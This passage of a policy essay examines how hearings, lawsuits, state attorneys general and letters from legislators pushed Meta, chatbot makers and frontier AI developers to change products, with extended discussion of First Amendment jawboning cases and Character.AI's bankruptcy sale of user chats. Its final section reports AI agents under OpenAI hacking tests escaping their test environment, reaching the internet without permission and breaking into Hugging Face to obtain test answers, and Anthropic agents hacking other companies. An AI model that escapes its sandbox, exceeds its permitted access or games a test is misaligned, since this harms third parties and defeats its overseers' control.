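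The same reasoning suggests that the settlement's size matters less than it seems. Meta will pay at most about $1.7 billion a year, roughly 1% of its 2024 revenue of about $164 billion. In cash, Meta gave up less than a tenth of the nearly $200 billion the states could have sought.

The product changes are harder for Meta to avoid by paying, because Judge Gonzalez Rogers signed the settlement as a consent judgment, which makes its terms a court order. If Meta broke them, the states could ask her to hold it in contempt. Paying a penalty would not release Meta from the terms, and she could keep increasing the penalty until it complied.

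| Source of pressure | Example | Who checks | Likely cost of reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Optional break reminder, 2021 | Journalists and campaigners | Bad publicity |
| Regulator's code | Private accounts for children, 2021 | The regulator | Investigation and possibly a fine |
| Civil penalty verdict | New Mexico, 2026 | No one, unless the court orders changes | Further lawsuits |
| Consent judgment | Two-hour limit, 2026 | Auditor, states and judge | Contempt of court |

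An independent auditor will have access to Meta's information and can take concerns to the attorneys general. According to the Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Jay Jones Announces a $17 Billion Landmark Settlement with Meta*, the auditor and the states will regularly assess whether Meta has introduced the features and whether they work. The assessments would answer the second question, which Wood's counts leave open, particularly if the states publish the results.

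It is too early to judge the settlement's effect, because Meta has six months from 26 August, until late February 2027, to make the product changes. The settlement leaves thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts in place, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Because Meta settled, the court never decided whether it had broken the law as the states alleged.

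Legal action was also slow. The states began investigating in 2021, sued in 2023 and settled in 2026. A teenager who was 13 when the investigation began will be an adult by the time Meta must introduce the new limits. Instagram paused its children's version within days of the *Journal*'s articles, but that was a far smaller concession than the settlement.

### Did the hearings feed the lawsuits?

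The hearings could have influenced the states' investigation, which began in 2021, the year Haugen and Mosseri testified. Nearly every state attorney general joined it. However, prosecutors could also read Haugen's documents in the newspapers. The leak may have led to both the hearings and the investigation, in which case the states might have sued even if Congress had done nothing. EPIC's statement that day credited the settlement to advocates, families and attorneys general, and did not mention Congress among them.

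The most damaging evidence in the Oakland case came from Meta's own files and staff. It showed, for example, how few people used Instagram's break reminder, which the Senate hearings had not brought out. Lawyers in a lawsuit can demand internal documents and question a witness for hours.

Hearings may also have helped the states' lawsuits by giving companies a reason to make public claims about safety. The day before Mosseri testified, Instagram published the flattering figure that over 90% of teenagers who set the reminder kept it. The states accused Meta of misleading the public about the risks of its products, and a case like that needs public statements to compare with internal records. The settlement now bars Meta from making false or misleading claims about its safety features, so a similarly selective figure could violate a court order.

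By 2026 Congress was also drawing on information from the courts. For example, five senators used a court filing to question Meta about its delay over private accounts.

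## When pressure on a company becomes unlawful

American legislators may criticise a company, embarrass it and ask it to change. But the First Amendment forbids officials to threaten a company into suppressing someone else's lawful speech, because the government could not suppress that speech itself. Courts call the permitted pressure persuasion and the forbidden pressure coercion. They developed this distinction mostly in cases about commissions, sheriffs and regulators, and it is hard to apply to legislators' letters.

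### Books, guns and social media

In 1956 Rhode Island's legislature created a commission to protect the morals of young people. The commission wrote to distributors about publications it found "objectionable", including the bestselling novel *Peyton Place*, according to Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago*. It could only recommend prosecution, but its letters said cooperation would make this unnecessary, and police visited distributors afterwards. Rhode Island's highest court thought the distributors were free to refuse. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the US Supreme Court disagreed and ruled against the commission despite its lack of formal power, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

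In 2015 a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois. Dart wanted to cut off money to Backpage, a website the Senate was also investigating, so he told Visa and Mastercard to "cease and desist" from letting customers use their cards there and cited a money-laundering law. The court found an implied threat of prosecution. Volokh (2025), a First Amendment scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, notes in his Senate testimony that Dart's staff had proposed reminding the companies of "their own potential liability".

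*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, who urged banks and insurers to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA alleged that she had also offered leniency to insurers that dropped it. The Supreme Court unanimously let the lawsuit proceed, reasoning that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly". The Court considered only whether the allegations, if true, described a violation, and did not decide what Vullo had done. Volokh, who thinks the principle is sound, was one of the NRA's lawyers.

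The Supreme Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri* a month later. Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users had sued over the Biden administration's efforts to get platforms to remove posts about COVID-19, elections and other subjects. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that officials had coerced or "significantly encouraged" the platforms. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

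*Censorship-by-Proxy* (Sperry, 2026) explains why the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* lacked standing. They wanted a court order covering future conduct, so they had to show that officials would probably cause a platform to restrict their posts soon. Jill Hines had the strongest case, but even she could not show this. Facebook had begun acting against her pages before almost all of its communications with the White House and the health agencies, and the pressure had subsided by 2022. An order against officials also would not have bound Facebook. Three dissenting justices thought it obvious that the pressure had affected some of Facebook's decisions about her. The majority in effect required strong proof that the pressure had caused the restrictions, which is as hard for a plaintiff to find as it is for a researcher.

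The Missouri case ended in March 2026 with a consent decree. According to the Free Speech Center, it bars the surgeon general, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the federal cybersecurity agency from coercing platforms to remove content. Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026) reports that the decree lasts ten years and protects only the plaintiffs, and that the Brownstone Institute, a critic, called its concessions "decorative". That criticism seems about right, because the decree does not cover Congress or the White House, whose officials the Fifth Circuit had accused of making threats. The Trump administration also gave up little by promising not to do what it had condemned its predecessor for doing.

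### Two letters from members of Congress

In September 2021 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amazon to complain about books that spread false claims about COVID-19. She named *The Truth About COVID-19*, co-written by Joseph Mercola, and asked Amazon to review its algorithms and, within 14 days, produce a plan to stop them from directing customers to such books. The book's authors and publisher sued her. They asked the court to order her to retract the letter, remove it from her website, and not send similar ones.

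They lost in the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Watford (2023), in *Kennedy, Jr. v. Warren*, weighed four factors:

- *Tone*: Warren accused Amazon of "peddling misinformation", but she asked for changes and did not order them. There was no sign that she followed up, even though Amazon kept selling the book.
- *Power*: a single senator could not punish Amazon by herself.
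- *Reaction*: nothing showed that Amazon had changed its algorithms or felt threatened.
- *Consequences*: Warren did not say what would happen if Amazon refused. She did call its conduct "potentially unlawful", but Watford thought this probably referred to an earlier complaint about face masks.

Barnes & Noble removed the book from its website the day after Warren published the letter. Watford thought the bookseller had more likely found her criticism convincing or feared a public backlash, and acting for either reason would be lawful.

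A second judge, Mark Bennett, agreed that the authors should lose at this early stage but thought a reasonable reader might find parts of the letter coercive. Warren belonged to the Senate majority and sat on a subcommittee that dealt with online commerce. She could have pushed for hearings and subpoenas, or asked the Justice Department to investigate. Bennett's account is closer to how companies probably see such letters. Amazon had little reason to fear Warren's own vote, but it had some reason to fear that she could prompt an official inquiry.

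The other case arose from Adam Schiff's 2019 letters about vaccine misinformation. The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, which publishes articles on vaccines, claimed that the letters had led platforms to make its material harder to find. In *Association of American Physicians & Surgeons v. Schiff*, Rogers (2022) rejected the claim for the D.C. Circuit because the group had not plausibly linked its losses to Schiff. Google had described its policy as longstanding, and Facebook and Twitter had announced changes before the June 2019 hearing at which Schiff questioned Section 230. Rogers thought the companies had much more likely responded to widespread public concern than to one legislator.

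One allegation fits the association's theory better. According to the complaint, Amazon removed two films about vaccines from its streaming service on 1 March 2019, the day Schiff wrote to the company. But Amazon acted so quickly that it may have decided to remove them before reading the letter, and the association had no stake in the films.

The ruling is consistent with the view that Schiff sped up some changes, because a plaintiff has to trace a particular injury to him, which is harder than showing that his letters had some influence. Goldman concludes in *Another Jawboning Case Fails in the Ninth Circuit* that the four-factor test makes most jawboning lawsuits unwinnable. He still disapproves of the letters, and wrote after the Schiff ruling that encouraging companies to target lawful speech is not an appropriate function for Congress.

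### Immunity for official acts

Members of Congress have a further defence in the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, under which no one may question them "in any other Place" about their speeches and debates. Courts have extended this protection to all "legislative acts", including votes, committee hearings, reports and subpoenas, so members cannot be sued over them.

The latest ruling, from July 2026, concerns Ralph de la Torre, the former chief executive of Steward Health Care. After he ignored a Senate subpoena, the Senate voted unanimously to hold him in criminal contempt. He then sued, claiming that the senators only wanted to humiliate him on television while he exercised his right to silence. Millett (2026), in *De la Torre v. Cassidy*, called him "completely wrong". Courts consider whether the subject falls within the committee's remit, and the senators' motives are irrelevant.

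It is less clear whether the clause protects a letter from one member. In *Association of American Physicians & Surgeons v. Schiff*, the trial judge held that it did, because Schiff was gathering information on a subject of possible legislation (Contreras, 2021). He had introduced a House resolution on vaccines within weeks of the first letters. The appeals court didn't need to decide the point.

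The scope of immunity for informal inquiries is unsettled. In a separate dispute over Representative Scott Perry's phone, Perry argued that a member's informal fact-finding on upcoming votes is always protected, while the trial judge held that it never is without the House's authorisation. The D.C. Circuit (2023) rejected both positions. A member who asks what a company does therefore has a better claim to immunity than one who asks it to stop selling a book, but many letters contain both requests.

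### Is a letter lawful only because it is weak?

The Warren ruling seems to make it hard for legislators to pressure companies both lawfully and effectively. Warren's letter was lawful partly because she couldn't punish Amazon, which also gave Amazon a reason to ignore it. Firm demands, repeated letters and stated consequences would have put more pressure on the company, but each would also have looked more coercive.

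A letter's strength doesn't determine whether it is lawful. The Rhode Island commission had no power to punish anyone, but it still broke the law. In a 2003 case that Volokh describes, the borough president of Staten Island objected to an anti-gay billboard. He had no direct control over billboards, but he reminded the company that owned it of the "substantial economic benefits" it earned in the borough. The appeals court held that a jury could treat this as a threat.

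Lawful pressure can also be effective. In the late 1990s two New York legislators accused X-Men Security, a company linked to the Nation of Islam, of various conspiracies and urged officials not to hire it. X-Men lost contracts as a result. A federal appeals court held that the legislators had a right to make these criticisms. In the earlier inequality, a legislator may raise R, the cost of bad publicity, almost without limit. The law mainly restricts threats of government punishment, which work through Δp and L. The studies of platforms' rule changes found that the changes were more strongly linked to critical coverage than to news of regulatory action, so legislators may lose little by relying on publicity.

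Legislators have the most legal protection when they use their most forceful tools. An executive who defies a committee's subpoena can face prison, yet the committee's members are safer from a lawsuit than a senator who writes a hostile letter on his own. However, a subpoena cannot make a company remove a post.

Courts have not settled whether a legislator's threat to pursue a bill can count as unlawful coercion. The Fifth Circuit treated officials' talk of changing the law as evidence of coercion, but those officials worked for the president. A senator needs a majority in both chambers to pass a bill, so a court would probably consider whether she chaired the relevant committee and had the votes.

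### When the demand is about a product

Most demands about teen safety concern how a product works. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Douek in *Government Platform Communication, Jawboning, and the First Amendment* that regulating ordinary goods and services has a different constitutional status from regulating speech. She added that companies also have different incentives to resist the two kinds of demand. Steel companies had a strong reason to refuse when President Kennedy pressed them to limit their prices, because higher prices meant more profit, whereas a single post matters little to a platform.

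Suppose a platform expects the repeal of Section 230 to cost it $2 billion, and refusing to remove a post raises the chance of repeal by one in 100 million. Refusing then costs $20 on average, far more than the post is likely to earn. If ending night-time notifications for teenagers would cost $40 million a year, agreeing to it would make sense only if refusing raised the chance of repeal by at least two percentage points. The First Amendment therefore mainly restricts threats over posts, where companies give way most easily, and leaves legislators freer to make threats over product design, where companies have more reason to resist.

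The 2019 letter from Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown to payment companies shows the difference.

| | Warren to Amazon, 2021 | Schatz and Brown to payment companies, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop promoting certain books | "Proceed with caution" on Libra |
| Power to punish alone | None | None |
| Stated consequence | None | Close scrutiny of all payment activities |
| Recipients' reaction | No known change to algorithms | All three withdrew within days |
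| Someone else's speech at stake | Yes | No |

The Libra letter looks more coercive than Warren's on two of the four factors, consequences and reaction. But joining a currency project is not speech, so the *Bantam Books* rule probably would not apply. Congress could have regulated Libra directly, so the senators were not using a threat to get around the Constitution.

Many demands affect both product design and speech. Senator Elizabeth Warren, for example, asked Amazon to change its algorithms in a way that would have made particular books harder to find. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that platforms have a First Amendment right to decide how to moderate content. Asking Instagram to silence notifications at night is therefore fairly safe, but threatening it unless it stops recommending posts about eating disorders is riskier, because Congress might not be able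 to require that by law.

### Should Congress restrict jawboning?

Will Duffield's paper for the Cato Institute argues for restricting informal pressure from legislators. A legislator needs a majority to pass a law but can pressure a platform alone. He thinks courts can do little about this, because vague threats are hard to challenge and successful ones are hard to detect. He has more faith in rules made by Congress and in voters choosing temperate officials. But members of Congress may be reluctant to adopt such rules, because they benefit from writing letters that pressure companies.

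Others think a broad ban would do more harm than good. *Testimony of Harold Feld* (Feld, 2025), given on behalf of the group Public Knowledge, argues that elected officials should use their position to promote their constituents' concerns, even when companies respond. Feld also says the *Murthy* ruling found no coercion, but the Court did not decide that question. Lakier points out that some contact is plainly useful, as when a platform asked a health agency whether a post really came from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist. She is more worried by an email in which a White House aide told Twitter to remove a parody account immediately, which it did. She criticizes the Missouri trial judge's 2023 ruling for treating both kinds of contact alike.

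Volokh also sees value in some requests, since a newspaper might want to know that a story would endanger an intelligence source. But he suggests that courts could treat occasional requests differently from an organised programme of them, and compares this with searches. Airport screeners who happen to find drugs may tell the police, but a federal appeals court objected when officials set up a system to encourage such reports.

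Critics of the Trump administration think it has redirected the pressure instead of ending it. Sperry, whose think tank receives some corporate funding, cites the FTC's conditions for the merger of the advertising giants Omnicom and Interpublic. The merged company may not steer clients' spending according to publishers' political views or journalistic standards. In April 2026 the FTC sued six advertising agencies on much the same theory that a federal judge had rejected three weeks earlier in a case brought by X. If advertisers can't easily avoid a platform, it has less reason to moderate content, so the FTC can influence moderation without contacting the platform.

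Public pressure can also work against an official, as it did after the FCC chair's warning over Jimmy Kimmel. ABC suspended Kimmel but brought him back the next week, after customers cancelled subscriptions to services owned by Disney, its parent company.

The Senate Commerce Committee held two hearings on jawboning in October 2025. At the second, on 29 October, Will Creeley, testifying for the free-speech group FIRE, explained why victims rarely win (Creeley, 2025, *Testimony of Will Creeley*). They cannot sue federal officials for damages over First Amendment violations, and they usually don't know that an official intervened. FIRE has drafted a model law that would require the government to disclose federal agencies' communications with social media companies about content, with limited exceptions. The committee has proposed similar disclosure, guidelines restricting officials' influence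 over moderation, and a way for platforms to report pressure. It also wants to stop federal AI programmes from curtailing speech in the name of preventing harm.

Disclosure would help courts and researchers with attribution, but both disclosure proposals target agencies, so a senator's call to a platform would stay private. The association that sued Schiff alleged he had negotiated the wording and timing of his letters with the companies before publishing them. It offered no evidence, and the court dismissed the claim as too vague. A disclosure rule that also covered Congress would have shown whether the allegation was true.

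## AI chatbots and minors

Companion chatbots are AI programs that act as a friend, partner or adviser. Teenagers also use general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT this way. From August 2025, American officials pressed the companies behind both with much the same tools they had used on Instagram.

| Date | Pressure | Company response |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 August 2025 | Reuters reported on Meta's chatbot rules; Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry | Meta had already withdrawn the passages; it restricted its chatbots further on 29 August |
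| 25–26 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies; a family sued OpenAI | OpenAI promised parental controls on 2 September |
| 11 September 2025 | The FTC demanded information from seven companies | None specific to the demand |
| 16 September 2025 | Bereaved parents testified to the Senate | OpenAI announced a plan to estimate users' ages |
| 28 October 2025 | Senators announced the GUARD Act | Character.AI announced an end to open-ended chat for under-18s the next day |

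### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta had an internal document describing what its chatbots could say. PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures* reports that the company had approved assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. Meta called the passages errors and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Reuters deserves the credit for that change, since Hawley opened his inquiry only after its article appeared.

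Two weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. Hawley and the attorneys general had both written to the company by then, so both may have contributed to the change. In January 2026, shortly before its trial in New Mexico, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

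Both measures were defaults, but the first is much harder to check than an Instagram setting such as private accounts, because a chatbot may follow a rule in one conversation and break it in the next. If a rule fails in one conversation in 1,000, a tester who tries 50 conversations has about a 95% chance of seeing no failure. Yet if teenagers hold a million conversations a day, the rule fails about 1,000 times a day. An outside audit would need many long conversations or access to the company's records.

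### OpenAI and the September 2025 hearing

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him towards it. A week later OpenAI promised parental controls. On 16 September Raine's father testified at a hearing of Hawley's subcommittee, and the same day OpenAI said it would build a system to estimate users' ages and give likely minors a more restricted ChatGPT. It launched the parental controls on 29 September.

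The pattern resembles Instagram's announcements before its own hearings. The hearing may well have determined when OpenAI made its second promise, but it can't explain the parental controls, which OpenAI had promised two weeks earlier. The lawsuit better explains those.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware also had leverage over OpenAI that few senators could match, because the company was controlled by a non-profit and they could have obstructed the restructuring it wanted. Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?* describes a letter in which both pressed the company on child safety that month, citing its charitable mission. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later said he was "encouraged" by the company's response.

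The parental controls are optional, because a parent and a teenager have to link their accounts. Instagram's similar tools reached fewer than 10% of its teenagers, and companies do not always want them to reach more. In a document among the court records that Norring attached to her Senate testimony, Snap described the main purpose of its own parental controls as providing "a feature we can point regulators, interested parents, and the press to", instead of urging every family to use them.

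The age system is a more substantial change because it applies even if parents do nothing. OpenAI began introducing it in January 2026. Its value depends on how many teenagers it mistakes for adults, which outsiders can't measure without the company's data.

### Character.AI and the GUARD Act

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users talk to characters that they or other people have created. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Her complaint alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). Other families also sued.

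On 28 October 2025 Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal announced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. The next day Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users would leave as a result.

One day is too short for a company to decide to give up a tenth of its users and design a replacement service for them. Character.AI may have known the bill was coming, and the bill may have affected the date. But the company's explanation cited news reports, parents, safety experts and questions from regulators. Those questions probably included the FTC's demand in September, which the company was legally required to answer, unlike a senator's letter. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) puts the lawsuits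 first among the reasons. So did Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, who told Bloomberg Government in *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen a company take responsibility in this way.

This was the most drastic voluntary change any company in these cases made to a product already in use. It removed the main feature for every user the company identified as a minor, and parents could not turn it back on. By comparison, Instagram's Take a Break reminder required almost no sacrifice from Meta.

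It is less clear whether the change worked. Kentucky became the first state to sue over chatbot harm on 8 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). In the complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General called the change "not a complete ban" and said Character.AI lacked effective age verification. These are allegations, and a state suing the company has reason to describe its product harshly. Even a complete ban would not show that teenagers were safer, because they could move to a less restricted chatbot.

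The GUARD Act moved slowly. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. At the end of June, the full Senate had still not voted on it. The bill would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves.

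*The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, objects that the bill would restrict speech, require intrusive age checks and leave parents no say. It also argues that companions can help minors as tutors or coaches. Character.AI's voluntary ban also leaves parents no say, but parents who dislike it can choose another company's product, and a law would remove that choice.

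### What drove the changes

According to Posos Devrani, Steve Wood found it unclear in his 2026 report what had driven the AI companies' recent changes. Wood suggested that American court cases over children's suicides may have contributed, along with enacted or proposed state laws.

That caution seems right, but his study helps to rule out British regulation as the cause. Britain's code was a strong rival explanation for Instagram's private accounts in 2021. It is a weaker one here because regulators have not updated the code for AI, and some standalone chatbots may fall outside the Online Safety Act. American pressure is therefore the more likely cause, and most of the American pressure that carried financial consequences came from courts and states.

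States were also legislating. In October 2025, California enacted a law that requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI and remind minors to take breaks. The governor vetoed a stricter bill, supported by Bonta, that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). In the earlier inequality, L was large and Δp may have been too, since a company that could show it had already acted might hope for a milder bill.

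Some companies tried to influence the bills directly. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products. Norring objected to a Colorado bill that, as she read it, would excuse a company if preventing the sexual abuse of a child was not "technically feasible".

Some chatbot makers had also begun changing their policies before anyone accused them of wrongdoing, to prepare for possible investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). We would expect the threat of regulation to have this effect, but companies rarely announce such changes, so nobody can count them.

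The pressure did not work on every company. xAI introduced sexually explicit chatbots in July 2025, and the next month the attorneys general warned xAI, Meta and OpenAI to restrict such material, according to *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI’s Policy Changes to Protect Younger and Vulnerable Users*. In 2026 a coalition of attorneys general demanded that xAI stop its Grok chatbot from generating non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material.

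### Were chatbot companies faster than social media?

The chatbot companies made their first concessions only slightly sooner than Instagram did, if at all. Instagram paused its children's version two weeks after the *Wall Street Journal*'s first article in September 2021. OpenAI took a week to promise parental controls, and Meta took two weeks to restrict its chatbots.

The chatbot companies made their deeper changes much sooner than Instagram did. Character.AI's ban came a year after Garcia sued, and OpenAI began rolling out its age system five months after the Raines sued. Instagram introduced Teen Accounts three years after the 2021 hearings, and its daily limit that only a parent can lift will arrive more than five years after the states began investigating.

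The best explanation is probably liability law. Norring testified that Snapchat executives told bereaved families who met them in 2021 that Section 230 barred them from suing. But Section 230 covers what users post, and it is much less likely to cover a chatbot's replies, which come from the company's own software. The courts have not settled the question. Chatbot companies therefore faced a serious risk of damages from the first lawsuit, while social media companies believed for years that they faced no such risk.

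Character.AI was also a small company with one product, so a few large verdicts that Meta could absorb could have destroyed it. The chatbot makers had also watched what happened to Instagram, and may have learned that optional tools would not satisfy anyone for long.

The comparison makes the chatbot companies look slightly quicker to act than they were, because it measures from the first lawsuit. Character.AI's ban came more than a year after Setzer's death.

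### What bankruptcy did to Character.AI's promises

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after its ban took effect. The ban was probably not the main cause, since the company lost only about a tenth of its users because of it. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company had also settled several families' lawsuits that year.

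The company then put its assets up for sale "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The assets included the app, the AI models and the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, of which 2.1 million belonged to registered minors. The ban had stopped teenagers from holding new conversations, but the company still had their old ones. Some were with characters posing as therapists. When consumer groups tested one such character, it replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

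Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. The company's template contract contained none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). In November, Character.AI signed a contract with a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs. This contract included statements by Character.AI about users' consent, age checks and minors, but they would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules of its own, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). The contract also called for a court order freeing the buyer from liability for past conversations.

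The earlier inequality shows why a bankrupt company has little reason to keep its promises. It has no future customers to lose, so R is close to zero. Any law passed next year will apply to the next owner, so L is also close to zero. That leaves only the money its assets can raise now for its creditors. The people who relied on the promise bear the loss, and in this case many of them were children.

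Forty-two attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) argues that the buyer could use the data without limit, could resell it, and would not have to honour users' requests to delete it. The states wanted the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from the sale.

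They got part of this. On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, and that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The opening bid had been $10 million plus some liabilities, so excluding minors' accounts and data evidently did not deter buyers. A judge still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

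Adults' chats will move with the platform. The company says users would otherwise lose their characters and histories, which is a fair reason for those who want to stay.

The exclusion also has gaps. It covers "under-18 users", so a person who was 16 when she confided in a chatbot in 2024 may now count as an adult, and so may a 14-year-old who gave a false birthday. The states had asked the court to consider users' ages when they wrote the chats. The sale also includes the AI models, and Jones points out that deleting conversations does not remove what a model learned from them. He cites FTC orders that made two companies destroy algorithms built on improperly obtained data.

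Even this partial protection had a legal basis that most voluntary promises lack. American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data when a company's privacy policy forbade it, and provides for an independent privacy ombudsman. Officials appointed one in November. No similar rule covers a promise to keep teenagers out of open-ended chats. Smirks and Pangs says it is committed to Character.AI's safety standards, but this too is voluntary. Unless the judge adds a condition or Congress passes the GUARD Act, only state law would limit its freedom to let 16-year-olds back in.

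## Letters and hearings aimed at frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. At first the industry's executives asked Congress for strict rules. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to the Senate an agency that would license powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was mostly fitting in with the mood, which had moved from restraining AI to building more of it. An executive's testimony is therefore a poor guide to what he will support under the next president.

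In 2024 a group of senators wrote to OpenAI about its safety practices. According to NewsBusters' *Dem Senators Demand Pre-Access to OpenAI Model*, they asked whether it would let government agencies test its next major model before release, and how it treated employees who raised concerns. NewsBusters, a conservative site, saw the first request as a possible new form of collusion between government and technology companies. By mid-2026 a presidential order provided for voluntary reviews before release, similar to what the senators wanted. Their letter probably had little influence on the order, because it came from a president of the other party after models had become much better at cyberattacks.

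### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. It suspected an AI agent, a program that acts with little human supervision. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards turned off. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its agents had hacked other companies during security tests.

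By the end of the month OpenAI had tightened controls on its research systems, shut down the unreleased model involved and promised a technical report. It had also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents behaved. The earliest congressional letter in the table below is dated 31 July, so the letters did not cause these steps.

Others were already pressing OpenAI, though. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) covered calls from within the industry on 24 July, the day OpenAI said it would publish a report. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) described two bills that members of Congress had proposed by 23 July. One would let federal authorities halt AI models, and the other would make developers submit their most powerful models to independent security audits.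 Fifteen state attorneys general also asked OpenAI for information, according to CyberScoop.

| Date | Who asked | Request | OpenAI's known answer | Known result by December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | Senator Mark Warner | A meeting with Altman, agenda undisclosed | Altman was due to attend | None |
| 31 July | Leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, from both parties | A briefing | None | None |
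| 10 August | 29 House Democrats | The incident's logs and answers to 23 questions | Replied on 31 August without the logs | Disclosed work on automated shutdown |
| 10 August | Senator Bernie Sanders | A pause in AI development | None | No pause |
| 9 September | Senator Richard Blumenthal | Answers to seven questions | None | None |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley | Documents and answers to 16 questions | A general statement | A hearing on 30 September |
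| 10 September | Senator Chris Van Hollen | Access to safety information for federal agencies | The same statement | None |

OpenAI may have answered some of these in private, but private conversations give outsiders little to judge. For example, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* that Warner had invited Altman and the head of the chip company Nvidia to his office, but Warner's spokesperson would not say what they would discuss.

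Andy Ogles, a Republican chairman, and his Democratic counterpart, Delia Ramirez, requested the briefing. In their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they also complained that AI companies' safeguards can stop defenders from using the models to investigate an attack. Legislators can therefore want safeguards to be both harder to evade and less restrictive.

### What OpenAI handed over

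The most detailed request came from 29 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui. Their letter, published by Representative Casar's office (2026), asked OpenAI to release the logs of the incident and answer 23 questions by 24 August. They asked, for example, how often its agents had acted outside their permitted limits in the past year and how many of those events it had disclosed. Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that they also wrote to Anthropic and wanted Congress to hold hearings.

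OpenAI published its report on 26 August and replied to the letter five days later. In a follow-up letter, Representative Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and wrote that it mostly pointed to that report and other published accounts. He listed nine subjects that OpenAI had not fully addressed, including whether it had told law enforcement and what had happened to the data its models took. He also thought Anthropic's reply was inadequate, and his office announced a new deadline of 15 September for both companies.

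The published reports still showed that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, that agents had first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity twice before the company stopped the tests. But OpenAI had promised its report before the House members wrote, so they can at most have influenced what the report covered.

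Casar wrote that the outside investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. They could not look into the agents' earlier use of message boards or a reported compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

OpenAI may have had a good reason to withhold the logs, since a record of successful break-ins could help other attackers. The House members made it easier to refuse by asking for a public release. OpenAI would have had a weaker reason to refuse a request to see the logs in confidence, although companies do not always trust Congress to keep information confidential.

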